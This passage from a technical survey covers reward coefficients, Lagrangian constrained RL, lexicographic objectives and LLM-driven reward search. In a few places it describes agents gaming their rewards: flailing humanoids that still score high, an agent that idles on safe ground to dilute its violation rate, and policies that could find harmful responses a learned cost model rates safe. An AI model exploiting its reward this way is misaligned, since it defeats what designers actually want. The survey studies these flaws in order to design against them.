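A realistic penalty makes early training difficult. A new policy that crashes on half its trips gets more reward by staying parked whenever the crash penalty exceeds 10. With a penalty of 1,000,000, it may learn to stay still long before it learns to drive. A good driver would get more reward than a parked one, but a policy that never moves gets no experience of driving well.

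Knox and colleagues suggest, but don't test, starting with a small collision coefficient and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated human arms trained to operate interfaces, found that too large a penalty on effort makes the agent fail the task.

The arm simulations also include cases where the coefficients mattered little. Without a penalty on effort, changing the coefficient on distance to the target by a factor of up to a thousand made hardly any difference. In a tracking task, any coefficient from 0.125 to 1 on the success bonus gave good results. The distance and success terms both favour reaching the target, so their ratio may not matter much, while the effort penalty works against them. Similarly, in the video game sweep, almost any coefficient worked until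 the requirements conflicted.

### Measuring which term drives behaviour

An agent that stands still might be avoiding a penalty, or it might not have discovered the reward for moving. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) presents value decomposition, which helps designers investigate the cause by learning a separate value function for each reward term.

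They built it into soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a Q-function, the expected return from taking an action and then following the current policy. Since the reward is a weighted sum, so is the Q-function:

$$Q(s,a) = w_1 Q_1(s,a) + \dots + w_n Q_n(s,a)$$

The algorithm improves the policy by shifting its action in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest. The influence of a term is the size of the change in this gradient when the designer leaves the term out. Only $w_k Q_k$ disappears from the sum, so the influence of term $k$ is

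$$I_k = |w_k|\,\|\nabla_a Q_k(s,a)\|$$

A reward term can have a large value and no influence on what the policy learns. If a term's expected return is 100 whatever the agent does next, that term contributes zero expected gradient. The same thing happens in GRPO when every response in a group earns the same amount from a term.

Doubling a coefficient doubles the term's influence on the current policy. But $Q_k$ is the term's expected return under that policy, so it changes as the policy learns. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a designer can't use the separate values to predict what a policy would do after retraining with new coefficients.

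In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had to cross obstacles, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had more influence than the reward. The expected reward for moving forward was close to zero, and in many episodes the robot didn't move. The researchers then started the penalty's coefficient near 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten runs, these robots made significantly more forward progress early in training than robots with a constant coefficient of 1. This is better evidence than most accounts of phased penalties, because only the coefficient's schedule changed. Training with the constant coefficient also eventually produced good policies, so the benefit was faster learning.

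Another of their examples has a fault that changing coefficients would not fix. In Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a small spacecraft, the predicted reward for landing stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator waited many steps before giving this reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed during the wait. Telling the agent how long the craft had been motionless improved the prediction. Without the separate values, a designer might have blamed the landing coefficient.

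Learning several value functions is harder than learning one. A simple version of the method performed clearly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic across eight tasks, and MacGlashan and colleagues closed the gap by changing how it combined and trained the value functions. The influence measure also needs a Q-function, which standard PPO and GRPO don't have. The effective weight of a reward term is the nearest equivalent for GRPO, but it measures the term's share of one update rather than the agent's expectations.

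### Checking coefficients before training

Training a policy for every new set of coefficients is slow. A designer can first check whether the reward function ranks examples of behaviour as a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It is Kendall's tau again, applied to a person's preferences between rollouts and the order of their returns. Without ties, it is

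$$\frac{\text{pairs in agreement} - \text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If a reward function agrees with a person on five pairs out of six, its score is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

In one study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of finished reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the reward functions and a ranked set of 12 rollouts, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the alignment scores, and to 95% with an added chart. But the rankings came from the task's own performance measure, so they were more reliable than a real expert's preferences would be.

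Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in a second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked another 11 practitioners to adjust the eight coefficients in Lunar Lander. Everyone saw 15 pairs of landings, an expert's preference for each pair, and each landing's return under the current coefficients. Six participants also saw the alignment score after every change.

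| | With alignment score | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average success at landing on the pad | 63% | 20% |
| Standard error | 18 points | 20 points |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The difference in success was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.042$). The group without the score averaged 20% success, with a standard error of 20 points. That is the largest standard error possible for five people with that average, and it occurs only if one person's coefficients succeed every time and the other four people's never do. So the coefficients in that group almost certainly either worked or failed outright.

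The score helped people choose better coefficients but hardly reduced the number of adjustments they made. It also can't show whether an algorithm will learn well from a reward. For example, adding a potential-based bonus can make learning much faster or slower, yet it leaves the score unchanged when the rollouts being compared start from the same distribution of states.

### Letting a language model choose

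Language models can now write reward functions, set the coefficients and revise both after each training run. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train agents for a realistic racing game. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, each a weighted sum. The system trained agents on five of them, a second model compared the results, and a person commented on the best agent. Three of the ten searches produced an agent that finished races in better positions than GT Sophy, an expert-designed agent that had beaten top human players.

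The alignment score was meant to pick the five most promising reward functions, but it needed about 100 preferences to predict which agent would do better. Each search collected at most 40, so Ma and colleagues conclude that picking reward functions this way probably helped little.

They also tested how far coefficients alone could explain a bad result. They took the final reward functions from two poor searches and changed only the coefficients to match the rewards from their best search as closely as possible on recorded driving. In both cases, the adjusted rewards correlated almost perfectly with those from the best search. After retraining, one agent improved, while the other finished in better positions but collided more often than expected, possibly because collisions take up very little of the recorded driving. Two reward functions can therefore match on nearly all of it and still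 penalise collisions differently.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods on simulated robots. Most generated eight reward functions per round for five rounds. Results could vary widely even in the first round. In one search for a reward to teach a robot arm to press a button, the best of the eight gave a success rate of 89% and the worst gave 0%.

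Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly retuned the coefficients instead of changing the terms. They didn't test this explanation by preventing one kind of change. Further rounds still helped on some tasks. When the researchers divided 16 attempts into rounds in different ways, a single round with no feedback did worst on three of ten robot-arm tasks, and the division made little difference on the other seven.

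They also measured whether revision brought the reward functions closer to the reference reward, which is the one that experts had written for each task and which the language model never saw. They used EPIC distance, which ignores differences in overall scale and those that potential-based shaping could produce. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two rewards after this adjustment, the distance is

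$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On the robot-arm tasks, three methods had an average distance of about 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, and a fourth had about 0.3. Over five rounds, the average distance rose slightly for all four. Across the 40 combinations of method and task, it fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Being closer to the reference reward also didn't predict a better benchmark score.

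Revision therefore improved the policies without recovering the experts' reward. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that how well a reward function works depends on the algorithm that learns from it. But the distance reflects every change to the reward function, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from changing coefficients.

Policies could also score high without behaving as people wanted. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated how natural the movements looked. On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid robot has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The panel was small and came from the research team, but the policies' flailing limbs were easy to see. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and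 these earned about as much. A search that adjusts coefficients only to raise this score could therefore keep or even reinforce such movements.

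## Tests of constraints against fixed coefficients

A designer who wants no more than 5% of responses over the length limit can set that 5% as a constraint and let the algorithm find the coefficient. Researchers have compared this approach with fixed coefficients in video games, driving, mathematics and other tasks. It usually came closer to the stated level, although most comparisons tried only a few fixed coefficients.

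### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process has one reward to maximize and one or more costs, each with a limit. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_k(\pi)$ is its expected total for cost $k$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \leq d_k \text{ for every } k$$

The limit $d_k$ is the constraint level. A policy is feasible if it keeps every cost within its limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. Reducing a cost further below its limit does not in itself improve the objective, whereas in a weighted sum every reduction does.

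The Lagrangian method turns this back into a weighted sum, but with coefficients that move during training:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(J_k(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier and can't be negative. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the multipliers still and improves the policy with PPO or a similar method, using the reward minus each cost times its multiplier. It then measures the costs and updates each multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

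$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - d_k)\big)$$

Suppose the cost is the share of responses over the length limit, the level is 5%, the step size is 2 and the multiplier starts at 0. A run might go like this:

| Round | Multiplier | Responses over the limit | Gap from 5% | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | +0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 25% | +0.20 | 1.10 |
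| 3 | 1.10 | 12% | +0.07 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 4% | −0.01 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 2% | −0.03 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1.16 | 4% | −0.01 | 1.14 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 5% | 0 | 1.14 |

The multiplier rises when more responses are too long than the constraint allows, and falls when fewer are. It ends at 1.14, a value the designer didn't have to guess. If the policy later became briefer and only 1% of responses were too long, the multiplier would drop by 0.08 per round, and correctness would account for more of the update. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed coefficient is the special case in which the step size is zero.

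A large multiplier $\lambda$ would make the policy updates large. SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, therefore divides the combined advantage by $1 + \lambda$, according to its documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*. At a multiplier of 1.14, the reward gets 47% of the weight and the cost gets 53%.

### Costs that count violations

The method only helps if the designer can set a sensible limit on the cost, which is hard when the cost is an arbitrary score added up over an episode. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find the range of the costs. Roy and colleagues instead use a cost of 1 on every step where the agent breaks a requirement and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with a violation, so a designer who wants to allow violations on at most 1% of steps can set the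 limit to 0.01.

Discounting would obscure the violation rate. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on the steps of a long episode add up to about 10, so violations at a 1% rate have a discounted sum of about 0.1. Roy and colleagues avoid this conversion by averaging violations over the steps in each batch, without discounting, when they update the multipliers.

In the arena from their coefficient sweep, agents trained this way reached the goal while meeting any one of five requirements. To test an impossible requirement, they told the agent never to touch the ground, then switched to a feasible requirement after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier grew without limit during the impossible phase, and performance collapsed. Training remained stable when they rescaled the multipliers so that the multipliers and the weight on the main reward added up to 1.

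After that rescaling, the multipliers for all five requirements left little weight for the main reward, and the agent learned to obey every requirement without ever doing the task. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. They also let its multiplier raise the weight on the main reward, which is given for progress towards the goal. The agent then learned the task much faster, and eventually met all five original requirements while reaching the goal. The method also worked on a larger, more realistic map with four requirements, though training took up to 50 million steps.

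The designer still had a target to adjust, but it described the policy's behaviour directly. Asking for 99% success is much easier than guessing how many points a goal should be worth relative to a step on lava.

### Seven runs or one

Ramirez and colleagues measured the tuning effort in two classification problems, which avoid much of the noise of reinforcement learning. In the first, a small network had to recognize handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. They searched for a suitable coefficient by repeatedly halving the range on a logarithmic scale:

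| Run | Coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search stopped at the seventh run because that run came within one percentage point of the target, though slightly on the wrong side. The coefficient worked smoothly here, and the only problem was that each guess required a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues say that overshooting hurts performance, but training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, so this example doesn't support that claim. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run. In their timing test, a constrained run took 1.6% longer than one with a fixed coefficient.

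The second problem had 400 points, half in each of two classes. A linear model had to classify them while giving the first class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed coefficients and then as step sizes for the Lagrange multiplier. No fixed coefficient came within a percentage point of 70%. A coefficient of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. The Lagrangian method reached 70% with 15 of the 20 step sizes, at an accuracy of 84%. It missed with the five smallest, including zero, because the multiplier couldn't grow fast enough.

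All the runs that reached the target finished with a multiplier of about 1.83 to 1.86, which is between the two coefficients. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might therefore have found a fixed coefficient that works. Their result is that a step size is easier to tune than a coefficient. Many step sizes work because the step size affects how quickly training reaches the target level, while a coefficient determines which level training reaches.

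Reinforcement learning studies have found similar results, though with less thorough searches over fixed coefficients. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) found that learned multipliers led to fewer and smaller violations than several fixed ones. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), two fixed penalty weights both missed the required probability of staying safe, while the Lagrangian method roughly met it. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) found that results on eight safety tasks were highly sensitive to the multiplier.

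The useful range also changes from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and recorded the highest one that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalized value. It was 1 in one task, 10 in two others and 30 in another two. A designer who chose 30 for one of the last two tasks and reused it in the first would lose much of the return.

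### Driving

Girgis and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison with GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan car journeys in NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene where the car commits a serious violation. The constrained versions maximized progress, comfort and similar qualities, subject to three requirements. The car had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases.

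The first stage of the test uses real scenes. The second uses synthetic scenes that start with the car in a slightly wrong position, so the planner has to correct it.

| Training method | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal coefficients, sum normalized | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal coefficients, terms normalized separately | 0.490 | 0.370 |
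| Informed coefficients, sum normalized | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Informed coefficients, terms normalized separately | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, sum normalized | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, terms normalized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Every version with fixed coefficients was worse than the model before reinforcement learning. With equal coefficients and a normalized sum, the progress score rose from 0.84 to 0.97, but the share of first-stage scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area fell from 79% to 63%. The informed coefficients put 80% of the weight on staying on the drivable area, the original model's weakest point among the three requirements. They helped a lot when the terms were normalized separately, but very little otherwise.

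The best constrained version kept the car on the drivable area in 93% of first-stage scenes, with a progress score of 0.80. Around step 2,500, the car was staying on the drivable area but had begun to collide more often, so the collision multiplier rose sharply and the drivable-area multiplier fell, as intended. When GRPO normalized the sum instead, the drivable-area multiplier climbed almost to its maximum, but the policy still missed the required level in training because the shared denominator distorted the multipliers' influence.

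PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with the same kind of multipliers, had the best second-stage score of the trained methods, so the advantage of constraints doesn't depend on GRPO. PPO-Lagrangian drove more cautiously than the best version of Constrained GRPO, with a second-stage progress score of 0.77 against 0.86, and it needed a second 3-billion-parameter network as its value function.

Girgis and colleagues give a single figure for each method, so the ranking of the constrained methods is uncertain. Luck alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 0.774 and the best fixed result of 0.623. But they tried only two sets of fixed coefficients, and a broader search could have narrowed the gap, especially since one change of coefficients, with separate normalization, had already added 0.133.

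### Grade-school mathematics

The same researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. They maximized a reward for brevity, subject to constraints on correctness, format and integer answers. They required 99% for format and integer answers at every size, and set the correctness threshold according to what they thought each model could achieve.

| Model size | Required correctness | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Constrained GRPO |
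|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 62.9% | 60.4% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0% | 64.2% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 88.7% |

Constrained GRPO, with each term normalized separately, solved more problems than GDPO at every model size. The smallest model gives the clearest evidence of a better trade-off between length and accuracy, because both methods produced responses of about 295 tokens and Constrained GRPO's accuracy was 8 points higher. At 7 billion parameters, Constrained GRPO led by 12 points, but its responses were twice as long, at 257 tokens against 127. Much of that lead may come from a different balance between length and accuracy, which GDPO might also have reached with a larger coefficient on correctness.

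In the grid world from their coefficient sweep, Girgis and colleagues allowed the agent to spend up to 1% of its steps on lava and up to 1% with a low battery. With separate normalization, violations rose towards these limits, which let the agent reach more goals. With a normalized sum, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. Results also varied more between the five runs.

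### Constraints in language model alignment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between responses, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied constraints to RLHF with several reward models, each scoring a different quality. Each model's score stops tracking better responses above a certain point, which depends on how the models' scores are correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used constraints to keep each score within its useful range, with the multipliers acting as weights that change during training. They also developed a way to search for those ranges within a single run.

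The original method passed each multiplier through a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method and found that tanh kept multipliers high for too long after the policy had met its constraints. The multipliers fall slowly because tanh flattens out at large values. An internal value of 3 gives a multiplier of 0.995, and a value of 1 still gives 0.76. The reimplementation instead cut off values outside −1 to 1.

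*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm, then maximizes the reward while constraining the average cost to stay below a threshold. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends this scheme to models that take images as well as text.

An average can hide a few very harmful responses, and several later methods address this problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. It also lists SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. Its own method adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost during generation, without changing the model's weights.

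*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that guarantees for Lagrangian training apply only to the average of the policies visited during a run, and that averaging a large language model's parameters does not produce this average policy. It returns to a fixed coefficient but applies it only to the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit, so the penalty disappears once the policy is within the limit, unlike in a weighted sum. To guarantee that the excess is at most $\epsilon$, the coefficient must be at least the maximum reward divided by $\epsilon$. With a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, that means a coefficient of at least 100. In practice the method uses a moderate value, which gives up that guarantee.

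*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) answers the same objection differently. It gives an update rule and proves that the final policy converges, not only the average over training.

### Multipliers that overshoot

In the numerical run above, the multiplier was still rising in round 3 while the share of long responses was already falling quickly, and the share then overshot to 2%. A multiplier is a running total of past gaps, so it reacts late. In real training, the constrained quantity can swing back and forth across the limit for a long time.

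Engineers know this problem from control systems such as thermostats. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the usual update corresponds to integral control, which responds only to accumulated error. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current gap, and a derivative term, which responds to how the cost is changing:

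$$\lambda = K_I \times \text{sum of gaps} + K_P \times \text{current gap} + K_D \times \text{change in cost}$$

This reduced the swings and gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks. Ramirez and colleagues show that damping can be essential. On their cosine problem, where every fixed coefficient leads to an extreme, the undamped method either oscillated or got stuck at one extreme. With a proportional term, it found the right answer at all eight constraint levels they tried.

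Other results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the plain and damped methods, even after a lot of tuning. The controllers also add settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that includes the plain and damped methods as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the instability that arises when every state has its own multiplier.

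*Lagrangian Methods*, from the OmniSafe library's documentation, warns that the agent may earn little reward if the starting multiplier and its step size are too large, and may break the constraints if they are too small. A wide range of step sizes worked for Ramirez and colleagues, but their classifier used all 400 points at every step, so its measurement of the gap was exact. A reinforcement learning algorithm estimates the gap from a few rollouts while the policy is changing.

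### Levels that no policy can reach

The multiplier for an impossible constraint never stops growing. Girgis and colleagues warn that one such constraint can stall progress on all the others, so they set lower correctness levels for smaller models. Ramirez and colleagues consider this growth useful because it signals to the designer that the requirement may be impossible, which a fixed coefficient does not do.

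Even a feasible limit can cause trouble if it leaves no slack. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the cost limit on Safety Gym from the usual 25 to 0, and the Lagrangian methods became unstable and earned little reward. One possible reason is that the update formula lowers the multiplier only when the cost is below the limit. The cost is never negative, so with a limit of 0, every accident during early exploration raises the multiplier permanently.

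### Costs that measure the wrong thing

A constraint controls only what its cost measures. In *Safe RLHF*, that cost comes from a learned model, which may be vulnerable to the same over-optimization as the reward models that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied. A policy could find harmful responses that the cost model rates as safe. Constraints may reduce this problem, since training pushes less to lower the cost once the policy is within the limit, but they don't correct the cost model's errors.

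Counting violations is more transparent, but an agent can lower its violation rate without making fewer mistakes. Two steps on lava during a 20-step trip are a 10% violation rate. If the agent then waits on safe ground until step 200, the rate falls to 1%. A designer who cares about the number of mistakes should limit the total per episode instead.

The estimate of the cost can also be wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) first set the multiplier using a neural network's prediction of future costs. The network's bias prevented the agent from learning safe behaviour, so the paper switched to the costs measured in each episode.

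### Levels met only in training

On GSM8K, all the constrained models met their required levels on the training problems, but Constrained GRPO fell short of the required correctness on new problems by 4, 10 and 6 percentage points, in order from the smallest model to the largest. PPO-Lagrangian missed it by 26 points on the 3-billion-parameter model. In the driving test, which used especially difficult scenes, no method reached 99% on the drivable area. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), which trained policies from stored data on 100 random problems, also found that a Lagrangian method often broke its constraints, especially when data was scarce.

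Ramirez and colleagues reply that a fixed coefficient doesn't solve this problem either. A stated level at least makes the shortfall visible. A designer can describe lowering a safety coefficient as routine tuning, but raising the permitted rate of unsafe responses from 1% to 3% openly changes the requirement. They recommend constraints only for non-negotiable requirements, and accept that a weighted sum may suit preferences with no natural threshold. For firm requirements, a designer can measure the rate on held-out data during training and, if the rate is too high, set a stricter training level.

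### When no fixed multiplier gives the right policy

Ordinary Lagrangian training fails on some constrained problems even with perfect information. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example with a base and two sites to monitor. From the base, the agent must go to one of the sites. At a site, it can stay or return to the base. Its goal is to maximize its time at the base while spending at least a third of its time at each site.

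Flipping a coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose instead that each step earns a fixed reward of 1 at the base, $\lambda_1$ at the first site and $\lambda_2$ at the second. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, leaving too little for the sites. If either multiplier is above 1, the best policy goes to the site with the larger one and stays there. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the coin flip has no advantage over the others.

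Lagrangian training therefore never settles on one policy. While the agent neglects the first site, that site's multiplier grows. Once it passes 1 and exceeds the other multiplier, the policy switches to staying at the first site, and the second site's multiplier starts to grow. The agent splits its time correctly on average over the whole run, but whichever policy the designer saves at the end is wrong because it neglects one site. In the experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the policy took about 8,000 rollouts to switch after the multiplier passed 1, because it had to relearn its behaviour each time.

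The remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state the policy observes. During training, the algorithm samples many values of the multipliers, and the policy learns the best behaviour for each. After training, the multipliers keep changing as the agent acts. With a step size of 0.5 and an update every ten steps, ten steps away from a site raise its multiplier by 0.17 and ten steps there lower it by 0.33. The multiplier records how much more time the agent needs to spend at the site, and the policy switches behaviour without relearning.

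Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour then meets every constraint in the long run, and that its return falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that some policy can exceed all the requirements and that training finds the best policy for every multiplier. They tested the method in a square area where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions, and all 100 test runs met all four requirements.

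This suits a robot on continuous patrol better than a chatbot, whose answer to one user would depend on how it had answered others. Language models may not need it as often, because a strong enough KL penalty makes the sudden switch between policies gradual.

Recording costs in the state also helps to limit the cost of each episode, rather than the average. *Saute RL* adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, a Lagrangian agent had an average cost of 17 during training, but the worst tenth of its episodes cost 51 or more. The agent with the budget in its state had an average cost of 0.2 and a cost of zero in at least 99% of episodes. Its task return was only slightly lower, at 2.81 against 2.91.

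Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, replace the multiplier with a potential that grows with the total violation so far. They include this total in the state and penalize the agent for each increase in the potential. As in potential-based shaping, only the final potential remains when these terms are summed, but here the remaining penalty is deliberate because it discourages violations. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the lost reward and the total violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a run 100 times as long has about a tenth as much of each per step.

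Even a fixed coefficient can enforce a limit on cost if the state includes the cost accumulated so far. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) penalize the agent only in episodes that exceed the cost budget, and prove that any sufficiently large coefficient keeps the best policy's average cost within that budget. The minimum coefficient needed depends on the best returns achievable with and without the constraint, which the designer doesn't know in advance. A coefficient far above the minimum can make the policy too cautious, so their algorithm starts with a high coefficient and cuts it by 5% whenever recent episodes have all stayed within the budget.

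## Tests of priority orders and gated rewards

A designer who wants an agent to be as safe as possible may not know what level of safety it can reach, and so can't set a sensible constraint. One alternative is to rank the goals, so that the agent maximizes safety and uses task performance only to choose between equally safe policies. Language model developers often use a looser version called a gated reward, such as a reward for brevity that a response gets only if it is correct.

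### Strict priority and very large coefficients

A lexicographic objective ranks policies by their score on the first goal, with the second goal only breaking ties. If safety $J_1$ comes before task return $J_2$, the best policy has the highest $J_2$ among the policies with the highest $J_1$.

A large enough coefficient on safety sometimes gives the same result. Of policies A, B and C from the earlier example, C has the highest safety return, and it has the highest weighted sum at any $w$ above 1.2. But suppose we add a policy D with a task return of 9 and a safety return of 9.99. C scores $10w$ and D scores $9 + 9.99w$, so C is now best only if $w$ is above 900.

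In general, if $\pi^*$ is the lexicographically best policy, the coefficient has to exceed

$$\frac{J_2(\pi) - J_2(\pi^*)}{J_1(\pi^*) - J_1(\pi)}$$

for every policy $\pi$ with a lower safety return. With finitely many states and actions, it is enough to check the deterministic policies. There are finitely many of those, so some finite coefficient works. To calculate it, however, the designer would need the returns of the best policy and its closest rivals, which means solving the problem first.

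If the options are continuous, there may be no coefficient that makes a weighted sum reproduce strict priority. Suppose an agent chooses a speed $x$ between 0 and 1, with a safety return of $1 - x^2$ and a task return of $x$. Strict priority for safety gives $x = 0$. Maximizing the sum with a weight $w$ on safety gives $x = 1/(2w)$ for any $w$ of at least 0.5, which is never zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes the general result that no way of assigning a single number to each pair of values in a square can preserve their lexicographic order. The practical difference can be tiny, since $w = 1000$ gives a speed of 0.0005.

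Policy D also illustrates the main objection to strict priority. A lexicographic objective ranks C above D, giving up a task return of 9 to gain 0.01 in safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that such objectives put even an infinitesimal gain on the first priority ahead of a large gain on the second. When outcomes depend on chance, some action almost always reduces the risk slightly, so task performance may never affect the choice.

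### Algorithms for a priority order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two families of algorithms. The value-based algorithms learn a separate Q-function for each reward. In each state, they keep the actions whose safety value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best. They then narrow these to the actions whose task value is within $\tau$ of the best remaining one, and pick one at random.

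Suppose three actions have safety values of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.50 and task values of 1, 6 and 9. A tolerance of 0.001 selects the action with a task value of 1, 0.05 selects the one with 6, and 0.5 selects the one with 9. Some tolerance is necessary because the values are estimates, and two equally safe actions will rarely have exactly equal estimates. Without a tolerance, noise would decide between them before their task values were considered.

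Skalse and colleagues prove that these algorithms find a lexicographically optimal policy in finite problems if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance is smaller than every gap between two actions' values. They acknowledge that the designer generally can't know in advance how small that is, so choosing a tolerance is difficult in a similar way to choosing a coefficient. For larger tolerances, they prove that the final policy's safety return falls short of the best by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent may give up a little safety in every state it visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 0.01, the shortfall can be as large as 1.

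The policy-based family works with PPO and similar algorithms. It first maximizes safety and records the level reached, then maximizes task return while using Lagrange multipliers to keep safety within $\tau$ of that level. To save time, it runs these steps simultaneously, with slower learning rates for lower-priority rewards. Each update still follows a weighted sum, but the algorithm sets the coefficients and finds the constraint level itself.

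Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with constrained ones, running each method ten times. One task was a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction on 10% of steps. The value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. This may be an example of the main objection, since going near an unsafe square always carried some risk. The lexicographic versions of PPO and A2C were about as safe as most of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

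In a second task, driving through a busy intersection, every method crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic methods still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, though a designer who put safety first might prefer a car that stayed still. These comparisons also don't show whether a well-tuned weighted sum would have done as well.

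### Coefficients of 1000 and 1 in GRPO

A designer using GRPO might try to give correctness priority by setting its coefficient to 1000 and the length coefficient to 1. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are within the length limit, including 6 of the 8 correct ones in the mixed group. The advantages are:

| Response | 8 of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, within limit | +1.0005 | +0.58 |
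| Correct, too long | +0.9985 | −1.73 |
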